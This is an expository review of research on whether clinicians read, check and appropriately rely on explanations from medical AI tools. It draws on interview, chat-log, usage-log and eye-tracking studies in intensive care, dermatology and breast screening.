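# Do clinicians read AI explanations? Skimming, checking and calibrated trust in medical AI

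## What is a clinician supposed to check, and what is well-calibrated trust?

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) lists uses that include diagnosing breast cancer and melanoma, adjusting drug doses and predicting the response to chemotherapy. Most of the best-performing models are black boxes, meaning a user cannot follow how they get from the patient's data to the advice. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which can be anything the system shows as grounds for its advice, from a coloured scan to several paragraphs of reasons. The clinician is supposed to use the explanation to judge the advice before acting on it. Whether clinicians do so is a separate question from whether the software is accurate.

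Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night with fever, low blood pressure and pain over one kidney. The doctor has to start an antibiotic before the laboratory can identify the bacterium. The hospital's decision support recommends ceftriaxone, a common first choice for such infections, and gives four paragraphs of reasons: the infection probably began in the urinary tract; the most likely bacterium is *E. coli*, which ceftriaxone usually kills; the drug needs no dose change for her weakened kidneys; and her record shows no resistant bacteria. The last reason is false, because two months ago another clinic filed a urine culture that grew *E. coli* resistant to ceftriaxone. She needs a different drug, even though most of the reasons are true and many doctors would have chosen ceftriaxone anyway.

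The patient is invented, but researchers are building models for this kind of decision. A 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, found several studies in which models could support the choice of antibiotic, but these studies do not show that patients do better.

### Kinds of explanation

In medical imaging the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that the model's output is most sensitive to. A radiologist can check whether the coloured area is where the abnormality lies. But as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, the map shows where the model focused, not what it focused on. The map can be centred on the right patch of lung even when the model has misread that patch.

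Nicolson and colleagues used a model that estimates the age of a fetus by matching parts of an ultrasound image to parts of images from its training data. They told sonographers to read each pair as "this looks like that". A sonographer can check whether the two parts really look alike and whether the resemblance is relevant to the fetus's age. This may be difficult. One sonographer complained that the marked box sometimes covered the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, while the fetus in the test image lay in a different position.

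A factor list names the measurements that contributed most to a prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed intensive-care clinicians a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the top three contributing factors in order. A nurse can check against the chart whether the breathing rate is really that high, and judge whether it is worrying, but this doesn't show whether the model used that measurement. For one patient, two methods of generating the list gave different factors for the same correct prediction. The top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the factors from the other did. Part of the reason, Hildt explains, is that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the one making the prediction.

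Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give reasons for their answers in sentences. A clinician can compare the claims about the patient with the chart and the claims about medicine with a guideline. If the model reasons step by step, the clinician can also check whether each step follows from the one before. The ceftriaxone advice would pass this last check, because the drug would be a sensible choice if the record showed no resistant bacteria, but that premise is false. Explanations also differ in faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A model can give medically sound reasons that had little to do with how it reached its recommendation.

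### Five steps to a successful check

The case for showing explanations usually rests on the assumption that people who can see a system's reasons will catch its errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) explain that, in theory, clinicians can use information about why the system made a suggestion to "debug" the decision to follow it. The European Union's AI Act similarly calls for human overseers who can correctly interpret a high-risk system's output. Not everyone agrees, and Hildt describes a dispute between two camps that remains unresolved largely because of a lack of data.

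In the antibiotic case the assumption holds only if the doctor does five things.

1. Look. The doctor has to turn to the explanation at all, instead of taking the name of the drug and moving on.
2. Read. The false statement is in the fourth paragraph, so a doctor who stops after the second never meets it.
3. Compare with the evidence. The sentence about resistant bacteria looks the same whether it is true or false. The doctor has to open the laboratory results, including those from the other clinic. This step is verification: testing advice against evidence that could show it to be wrong.
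4. Notice the conflict. A culture report lists many drugs, and the doctor has to see that ceftriaxone is among those that will not work.
5. Override. The doctor has to choose another drug, which may mean waking a senior colleague or writing a justification.

The check succeeds only if the doctor completes all of these steps, so their probabilities multiply. If a doctor completed each one nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones had gone well, the whole check would succeed only 59% of the time. The nine in ten is made up, but it illustrates how a fairly conscientious doctor could still miss a large share of errors. A remedy aimed at one step, such as a clearer layout, can at most prevent the failures at that step.

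The third step requires evidence to compare the explanation with. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) calls explanations critical in poorer countries because objective data for confirming a diagnosis are often scarce there. But that scarcity also leaves clinicians with less to check an explanation against, so explanations may support checking least in the places that need it most.

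Doctors can also catch an error without using the explanation. In interviews about KINBIOTICS, a pilot system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis, one clinician dismissed a suggestion of piperacillin/tazobactam as "very far-fetched" for a patient newly arrived at the hospital. According to *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)* (2025), plausibility was one of the two main factors in whether clinicians approved of a recommendation. Judging plausibility means comparing advice with what one already expects. This catches odd advice but misses advice like the ceftriaxone example, which is wrong for this patient but ordinary for most others. It also complicates the research, because a clinician's rejection of wrong advice doesn't show that the explanation helped.

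### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on these failures borrows much of its vocabulary from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that opens with examples from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which in medicine means how far the advice changes the clinician's decision.

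Trust influences how much clinicians rely on a tool but doesn't determine it. A doctor may trust the antibiotic system but have no time to open it. Another may doubt it but follow its advice anyway, because six patients are waiting and the advice is at least defensible. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask clinicians how much they trust a tool.

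Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. On their graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust is a diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the antibiotic system is right for 95% of patients with a first infection and for 65% of patients who have carried resistant bacteria, and that the two groups are equally large. A doctor who expects it to be right 80% of the time for every patient has calibrated trust on average but no resolution, and will check too little in the group where the system fails most. For a clinician treating one patient, calibration therefore has to mean a match between trust in this piece of advice and the chance that it is right.

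Lee and See thought that information about how a system works could improve the match between people's trust and the system's capabilities, but warned that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust". People also have to be able to take the information in. The warning came well over a decade before the current wave of medical AI, but largely applies to it.

Poorly calibrated trust can lead people to follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). Hildt describes what looks like under-reliance. A model trained on emergency calls in Copenhagen recognised cardiac arrests faster than human dispatchers and missed fewer. In a later randomised trial, it alerted dispatchers during live calls without giving reasons, but they did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. Those who received alerts seem to have neglected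 them. Nobody has studied why, but the model's many false alarms may have given them reason to ignore the alerts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and to overlook, or not seek, contrary information. It is one cause of over-reliance and is easily confused with it. A doctor who follows wrong advice without ever opening the laboratory results shows automation bias. Another doctor searches the results carefully but misses an old culture because another clinic's files are unavailable. This doctor also follows wrong advice, but a warning about complacency would not help.

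### Two measures and 100 patients

For decisions that involve a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure the influence of advice:

influence of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Nagendran and colleagues applied this formula to intensive-care doctors who prescribed fluids and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. If a doctor plans 200 ml of fluid an hour, the system advises 400 and the doctor settles on 300, the influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it. Values below 0 mean that the doctor moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean that the doctor overshot it. The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator approaches zero; Nicolson and colleagues left out images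 on which the sonographer and the model began less than a week apart. A bigger limitation is that the influence is 0.5 whether 400 ml is the right dose or a dangerous one. The formula also doesn't work for choices that aren't on a numerical scale, such as which of two antibiotics to prescribe.

The other measure is a pair of rates: how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Many studies report cruder measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether participants were right to agree or switch.

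Even the pair of rates can mislead, because a doctor who would have chosen ceftriaxone anyway has not relied on the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only for cases in which the person and the AI start with different answers. To find those cases, experimenters must ask for the participant's own answer first. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such stage and that people may cling to their first guess. Asking first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, so clinicians in these studies may be more careful than they would be on a ward.

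The two rates can be combined using a hypothetical system that advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. This example assumes that a clinician who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer, and that one who rejects right advice makes a mistake. The number of correct decisions is the number of cases where the clinician follows right advice plus the number where they override wrong advice, which is the sum that Schoeffer and colleagues use.

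| The clinician follows | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| 90% of both | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| 80% of both | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Two of these clinicians each follow 80 pieces of advice, but one makes 16 more correct decisions because they differ in which advice they reject. Clinicians who cannot tell right advice from wrong do best by accepting all of it, but then they contribute nothing to the decisions. So an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow more advice, without making them better at spotting errors.

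Scepticism also causes errors when the system is good. A clinician who rejects 10% of the system's 80 correct recommendations loses eight correct decisions, and must catch more than eight of its 20 errors to do better than blind acceptance. If the system were right about 95 of the 100 patients, rejecting 10% of its correct advice would lose nine or ten correct decisions, more than the five gained by catching every error.

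Experiments outside medicine show the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw two separate AI conclusions, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Written explanations likewise led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often. They also improved accuracy, as one would expect when people follow more advice that is mostly right.

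Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which online workers answered law-school admission questions with AI help. They measured separately how much participants lost by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and how much they lost by following it on the wrong questions. Participants did rely on the AI too much, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. This suggests that telling right advice from wrong matters more than the overall level of trust, at least for lay people on a test. The field has mostly studied lay people, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

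Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equal, but in medicine some do more harm than others. A doctor who needlessly rejects ceftriaxone will often pick another drug that works, while one who wrongly accepts it may leave a septic patient without effective treatment until the new culture comes back. A clinician who follows 75% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice makes 78 correct decisions, two fewer than one who accepts everything. Many hospitals would probably still prefer the first clinician, who acts on two pieces of wrong advice instead of 20.

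## Do clinicians read a model's reasoning in full?

The most direct study of whether clinicians read a language model's explanations found that they mostly read selectively. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians work through two difficult cases with a language model. In 70% of encounters (one clinician working on one case), the clinician scanned the answer for particular words, numbers or cues instead of reading it all.

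### Two transplant patients and a chatbot

Of the 12 participants, six were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and six were trainees. Their average age was 33, and internal medicine was the most common specialty. Each spent about 90 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud as they worked. Seven could use the model however they liked. The other five had to write a consult note to a specialist during the first case and use it as their prompt, which seems to have led them to examine the answers more critically.

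The researchers built both cases from real patients' records. The first patient is a 44-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis and a double lung transplant who has sepsis and pneumonia. Her antibiotic, vancomycin, has made her vomit, and the clinician has to find a replacement that suits her weak kidneys, severe penicillin allergy and anti-rejection drugs. The second is a 67-year-old man with a kidney transplant who arrives in septic shock with fluid in his lungs. The clinician names the first three things to do, and a day later has to decide whether to change the patient's antibiotics based on incomplete culture results. Reasonable doctors could disagree about both cases, so one might expect clinicians to be interested in the model's reasons.

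The participants mostly read only a small part of the model's answers. One hospitalist, a doctor who looks after inpatients, said a complete antibiotic plan aloud and only then asked the model how to dose vancomycin in a patient with poor kidney function. The answer ran to several paragraphs and included a rationale and alternative treatments. The hospitalist stopped reading once the dosing information appeared, and described the aim as "looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". Another participant skimmed the first few lines, searched the answer for the name of one drug, answered the task question and never went back to the text. A third described "skimming until I see the number or the drug name I care about".

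A clinician who searches for a dose learns something new, but the hospitalist wanted what Rahdari and colleagues call a validation signal, a cue that the clinician takes as confirming a plan already formed. A long answer that broadly agrees with the plan will usually contain one. Seeing ceftriaxone named in the first line would be enough for a doctor who already had it in mind.

Participants also ignored the model's hedging. When it sorted possible diagnoses from "most likely" to "rare but possible", one clinician asked which it would actually choose and then picked one. Another wanted to know only whether a treatment was acceptable. Hedges are a rough guide to how likely an answer is to be right, but they may be the only guide a chatbot's answer contains. A clinician who ignores them has less information for deciding which answers to trust less.

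In 86% of encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as guidelines, doses and contraindications, and did not discuss the diagnosis or treatment plan with it. This was partly deliberate. Several said they knew the model could reason further, and one kept the questions narrow because it otherwise produced too much text. Skipping the reasons for a prescribing recommendation is more worrying than skipping unrequested paragraphs about other drugs when looking up a dose, because the clinician may be about to follow the recommendation. Rahdari and colleagues don't break down the 70% figure by type of question, but since most encounters were look-ups, much of the skipped text was probably of the less worrying kind.

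The clinicians nevertheless gave the model a rich description of the patient in 82% of encounters, partly because one task told them to copy the case into the chat. Chat logs from a separate trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, were similarly mixed. Many physicians pasted in the whole vignette, about a patient with chest pain, while others asked what the guidelines recommend. Chat logs don't show, however, how much of the reply anyone reads.

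Clinicians asked at least one follow-up question in about 40% of encounters, but Rahdari and colleagues report that the model's additional reasoning rarely led anyone to change their original plan. They give no figure for how often it did.

### How solid is the 70%?

The percentages come from transcripts, and Rahdari and colleagues wrote 15 questions about each encounter, including whether the clinician read the response in full or scanned it. The lead researcher first coded all the transcripts by hand. The researchers then ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, five separate times on every question and required it to quote evidence from the transcript. They compared the two sets of labels before settling the final ones.

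On the reading question, the five AI coders all gave the same label in 70.6% of encounters (that this is so close to the share who scanned is a coincidence). Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.327. Kappa measures how far coders agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means the coders agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Fleiss' version handles more than two coders. The table gives the main findings, each with the reliability of the coding question behind it.

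| What the clinician did | Share of encounters | Fleiss' kappa among the AI coders | AI majority's agreement with the human coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the model to look up information | 86% | 0.582 | 91.7% |
| Gave rich case context | 82% | 0.493 | 91.7% |
| Scanned the answer selectively | 70% | 0.327 | 95.8% |
| Asked a follow-up question | about 40% | 0.763 | not reported |

The reading question, which produced the study's most interesting result, has the second-lowest kappa of the 14 questions that have one. This may overstate how unreliable the coding is, because kappa falls when coders use one label most of the time. Suppose two coders each label 90% of encounters as scanning. They would agree on 82% of encounters by chance, so if they agreed on 88%, kappa would be only 0.33. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) contains a real example. Two physicians each agreed with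 an automated judge on about 82% of a set of medical answers, and the kappas were 0.36 and 0.26.

Another explanation is that a transcript is poor evidence of reading. It misses anything people read silently, and people who say they are skimming may take in more than they admit. Eye-tracking avoids this problem by recording where people look.

The other reliability figure is better. The AI coders' majority label matched the human coder's label 95.8% of the time, which corresponds to 23 of 24 encounters. Labelling every encounter as scanning would have matched only about 70% of the human's labels, assuming those were close to the final ones. But only one person did the human coding, and two coders working from the same transcript can agree perfectly while both are wrong about what the clinician read.

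Rahdari and colleagues give no denominators for their percentages. Twelve clinicians with two cases each make at most 24 encounters, so 70% is about 17 encounters. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 85%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each clinician contributes two encounters. The 70% also pools clinicians who used the model freely with those who had to write a consult note first. The evidence suggests that selective scanning was common in this group, but it doesn't establish that 70% of clinicians skim.

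The setting could have raised or lowered the figure. Participants knew researchers were watching, and in one task they had to go through the response and say whether they agreed with it, which should have encouraged reading. But no real patient would suffer if they missed something. Thinking aloud may also have mattered. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), an experiment outside medicine, people who thought aloud took longer over problems than people who worked silently, but solved almost as many (49% against 53%). If clinicians behave similarly, thinking aloud probably changed their pace more than their decisions.

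The study's biggest gap is that the researchers planted no errors in the model's answers. They recorded whether clinicians judged an answer correct, but did not test whether clinicians caught wrong answers. The study therefore can't show whether skimming was always harmless or sometimes made clinicians miss a warning that would have changed the treatment.

### Maximizers and satisficers

Before the sessions, participants filled in three questionnaires about how they think and make decisions. One, the Maximization Scale, distinguishes "maximizers", who look for the best option, from "satisficers", who settle for one that is good enough. Rahdari and colleagues found that maximizers tended to use the model to confirm decisions they had already thought through, and stopped when they found a confirming cue. Satisficers more often used the output to help them think. One satisficer wanted to know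 which of two drugs would cause fewer stomach problems and expected the answer to guide the choice. Another disputed the model's description of a patient and thought it should have emphasised his breathing.

The names suggest the opposite, that people who settle for "good enough" would stop reading sooner. The scale may partly explain this result. The two groups had similarly high standards and differed most in how hard they found it to commit to a decision, so a "maximizer" in this study was largely someone who finds deciding difficult. Such a person might well go to a chatbot for reassurance, although this is a guess.

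Individual participants also fit the pattern less neatly than the group descriptions do. The clinician who skimmed until a number or a drug name appeared was a satisficer, as was one of the three who said, with the answer still on the screen, that they had seen enough. One of the maximizers liked an answer because it justified the choice of drug, which shows at least some interest in reasons.

A sample of twelve people is too small to show much about any of this. Rahdari and colleagues illustrate the split with five clinicians from each group. Suppose four of the five maximizers but only one of the five satisficers had sought confirmation. Even if decision style made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five. Scores on the other two questionnaires had no clear link with how people used the model, and the more scales researchers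 try, the more likely one is to seem to matter by chance. The split is worth testing in a larger group, but for now a hospital couldn't use it to predict which of its doctors will skim.

### What physicians say they do

Interviews give a more flattering picture but don't contradict the other evidence. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, asked 22 US generalist physicians to complete three mock cases with ChatGPT-4 and then interviewed them. At least half had three years of experience or less. The physicians described using their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the chatbot's output were relevant, a role the researchers called "physician as filter". They saw chatbots as on a continuum with other information resources. One of Rahdari and colleagues' participants similarly compared the model to a faster version of UpToDate,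 a medical reference database.

The word "filter" suggests that a physician reads the whole answer and then sorts it. Rahdari and colleagues' observations suggest that clinicians do much of the sorting earlier, by scrolling past most of the text. Interviews can't settle which description is more accurate, because people may not notice what they skip.

Both studies suggest that clinicians judge the output mainly by what they already know or have decided. This resembles the plausibility check that clinicians applied to the KINBIOTICS sepsis system, and it is weaker than verification. Kerman and colleagues found that trust in the chatbot's output depended on the physician's clinical knowledge. If so, the check should work best on topics the physician already understands, where they least need advice. It can't work at all on facts the physician would have to look up, such as the ceftriaxone patient's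 earlier urine culture.

Survey answers also suggest limited checking. In a survey by EBSCO, which sells the clinical reference tool DynaMed, more than half of the nurse practitioners said they manually verify AI advice 26–50% of the time, which leaves at least half of the advice unverified. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a vendor and "verify" could mean anything from opening a guideline to thinking for a moment.

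Physicians can evaluate a model's reasoning when asked to. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of nine invented cases, written by language models and by other physicians. The analyses covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Models that did better on standard medical tests also got better ratings, although the ratings rose more slowly among the highest-scoring models. But these physicians had agreed to evaluate the analyses, whereas a doctor treating a patient on a ward can ignore the reasoning.

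### Logs from tools in daily use

Solid published figures on how often clinicians open AI explanations, or how long they spend on AI text, are hard to find. Hospitals could in principle use click records to count how often clinicians open explanations, but the available logs measure other, closely related things.

The largest set comes from Scout, a language-model tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about a patient's record. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but it suits a study of checking because every claim it makes carries a citation. Clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the note or data point behind the claim. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users submitted over 11 months. Their results cover who used Scout, what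 they asked for, what it cost and how long it took to answer (a median of 40 seconds), but not how often users opened an evidence card.

This count matters more because Duke's users asked for summaries in 40% of tasks and simple retrieval in only 16%. The look-up habit that Rahdari and colleagues saw therefore doesn't extend to every tool. People often ask for a summary to avoid reading the chart, and a user who then ignores the citations may never see the original record.

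Duke also relies on users to check the model's output. Users can save a prompt for reuse, and anyone who is the only user of a prompt must validate its output each time. By the end of the study, users had saved 752 prompts, of which two had completed approval for use across the health system. A glance at the output may not be enough to catch errors. When clinicians tested a discharge-summary task, they found that the model occasionally misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task before any such output reached a patient's chart.

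In an earlier trial, reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinicians and other staff ten cases each, five with Scout and five with the ordinary health record alone. Cases took an average of 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 without it. These times cover the whole task, including writing the prompt and waiting for the reply, so they don't show how long people spent reading the reply. The researchers had also told participants to verify their work, so the trial can't show whether people check the reply when nobody asks them to.

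Participants in the trial thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, although graders who didn't know which tool each participant had used found the work no less accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find information in a record themselves become familiar with the source and feel surer of the result. User ratings from the pilot that ran alongside the trial can't replace data on what clinicians read either, because users rated only 4.2% of 6,641 interactions.

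One hospital tool with published data on clicks is CONCERN, an early warning system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict which patients may deteriorate. It shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name, and clicking on the circle opens a screen with details of the prediction. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* used logs from a trial in four hospitals to compare how often clinicians opened that screen for different groups of patients. It found no significant differences by sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. This is reassuring about fairness, but it doesn't show how often clinicians opened the screen overall. The trial also linked CONCERN to a 36% lower risk of death in hospital, but this doesn't show that the detailed screen helped, since a nurse can respond to a red circle without clicking on it.

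Citations may discourage readers from opening the sources. The physicians Kerman and colleagues interviewed trusted chatbots less when they gave no references, but a physician can value a reference without opening it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) points out that health professionals may not have time to check cited sources, and that readers often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an experiment with cited advice on dermatology cases, likewise concludes that a displayed source can take the place of scrutiny. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

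Even a full count of clicks would overstate how much users check. Gao and colleagues reviewed 187 of Scout's claims about five patients and judged six to be unsupported. Some errors came from outdated notes that newer ones contradicted. A user who clicked the citation for such a claim could find a real note that matched it, and would have to read further in the record to discover that the claim was no longer true.

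## Do clinicians look harder at explanations when the advice is wrong?

Skimming would matter less if clinicians slowed down whenever the advice was wrong. Early eye-tracking studies suggest that clinicians look harder at advice they disagree with, but don't show that they look much harder at the explanation. When the AI misses something, clinicians may even search slightly less.

### What an eye-tracker records

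An eye-tracker films the pupils and estimates where a person is looking. In reading, the eye rests on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds and then jumps seven to nine letters ahead, according to *EMTeC* (2025), a collection of recordings of people reading machine-written text. The rests are called fixations, and the eye takes in nothing during the jumps. Researchers count fixations, measure dwell time (the total time the gaze stays within a region such as a heat map), and can also count gaze transitions, which are moves from one region to another. Transitions are arguably the best of these measures for studying whether doctors check explanations, because a doctor who compares an explanation with the chart has to look from one to the other. However, the main clinical studies of explanations report fixation counts.

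Eye movements can distinguish skimming from careful reading. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) had 28 medical students read some five-line patient descriptions carefully and skim others for the gist. When skimming, the students covered 471 words a minute instead of 202 and made 38 fixations per description instead of 83.

In another experiment, 20 students read single sentences, some of them false, such as one claiming that type 2 diabetes can cause "panda eyes". When reading carefully, students spent 410 milliseconds longer re-reading false sentences than true ones. When they skimmed, the difference was 74 milliseconds and not statistically significant. Skimmers re-read so little that a small effect would be hard to detect, but false sentences clearly prompted less extra re-reading than they did during careful reading. Even careful reading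 might not help with the false sentence in the ceftriaxone example, because it contradicts the patient's record rather than medical knowledge.

Gaze is only an indirect measure of reading, and a weaker measure of understanding. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that responds to users' eye movements, warns that the same gaze pattern can reflect confusion, verification, familiarity, fatigue or strategic reading. A doctor who looks at a sentence three times may therefore be tired rather than checking it.

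### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The most direct test is the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital's simulation suite. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter playing the nurse asked the doctor what doses of fluid and noradrenaline to give for the next hour. A large television then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription.

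The researchers had made up the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The explanations were:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
- the predicted effect of the dose change on the patient's short-term risk of death
- a list of the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation
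- the three past cases that had most influenced the system during training.

Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation.

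The contrast is smaller in relative terms, since fixations rose by 37% on the whole screen and by 25% on the explanations. More importantly, the sample was small, and Nagendran and colleagues warn that their study lacked the statistical power to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. Based on their confidence intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 fewer fixations to 42 more, a range that includes both no increase and an increase of more than half. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that doctors look more at explanations when advice is dangerous, but it can't rule this out.

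Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so differences in the explanations can't account for differences in gaze. But this means that doctors couldn't identify unsafe advice by noticing a worse explanation. They may have recognized it from the dose alone, since the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had just chosen their own. An ordinary-looking error, such as ceftriaxone for a resistant infection, might not have drawn extra attention even to the recommendation.

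The doctors didn't ignore the explanations, and looked at each one between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as its size in their field of view would predict. But they may have studied the AI's output less intently than the chart, monitor and mannequin. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output, against 12 for the rest. Other differences between reading a television screen and reading a dense paper chart might also explain the gap.

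Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong link between how many gaze fixations a doctor made and how much the advice changed the dose.

### Dermatologists who disagree with the AI

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a larger study with 76 dermatologists. Each had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified images while seeing the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later they diagnosed the same images again, with an added explanation that named the visual features behind the AI's diagnosis and outlined them on the image. Webcams tracked the eyes of about two-thirds of the dermatologists, and a dedicated device tracked the other 25.

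The dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the gain, although Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before. In the 753 cases with gaze data, the dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from following the AI more often, since its advice was mostly right.

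The gaze results resemble those from intensive care. The table shows average fixations in both studies, but the absolute counts aren't comparable between them because the tasks and equipment differed.

| What the researchers counted | Advice safe, or doctor agreed | Advice unsafe, or doctor disagreed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues: whole AI screen | 704 | 962 | 37% |
| Nagendran and colleagues: explanations | 75 | 94 | 25% (not significant) |
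| Chanda and colleagues: round without explanations | 14.2 | 19.6 | 38% |
| Chanda and colleagues: round with explanations | 16.7 | 22.7 | 36% |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of mental effort, which they suggest explanations may have redirected towards understanding the AI's justification. But disagreement raised fixations by about the same proportion when there was no explanation, so the dermatologists may simply have looked again at the mole. Chanda and colleagues report fixations only for the whole display, so it's unclear whether the extra ones were on the mole or the explanation.

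Disagreement is also a poor measure of whether the advice was wrong. The researchers compared the AI's diagnosis with the dermatologist's final one, so a dermatologist who hesitated over wrong advice and then accepted it counts as agreeing. Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations when they looked only at cases where the AI was wrong. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether explanations help when the advice is wrong.

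More experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer fixations, probably because they know where to look, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean carelessness. The count also depends on the equipment. When dermatologists agreed with the AI and had no explanation from it, the webcam recorded about 8 fixations per image and the dedicated eye tracker about 19.

### Marks on mammograms and chest X-rays

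In breast screening, the AI's advice is often a mark on the image with a suspicion score. The mark is both the advice and its explanation, so studies of these systems can't measure attention to the explanation separately. They do show how attention to the rest of the image changes. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area around a lesion instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their overall accuracy improved.

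This is an efficient way to search if the marks are in the right places, but it could be dangerous if the AI misses a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10 British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second (0.44 instead of 0.47).

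A 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers found so many fewer cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, which the fixation rate doesn't measure.

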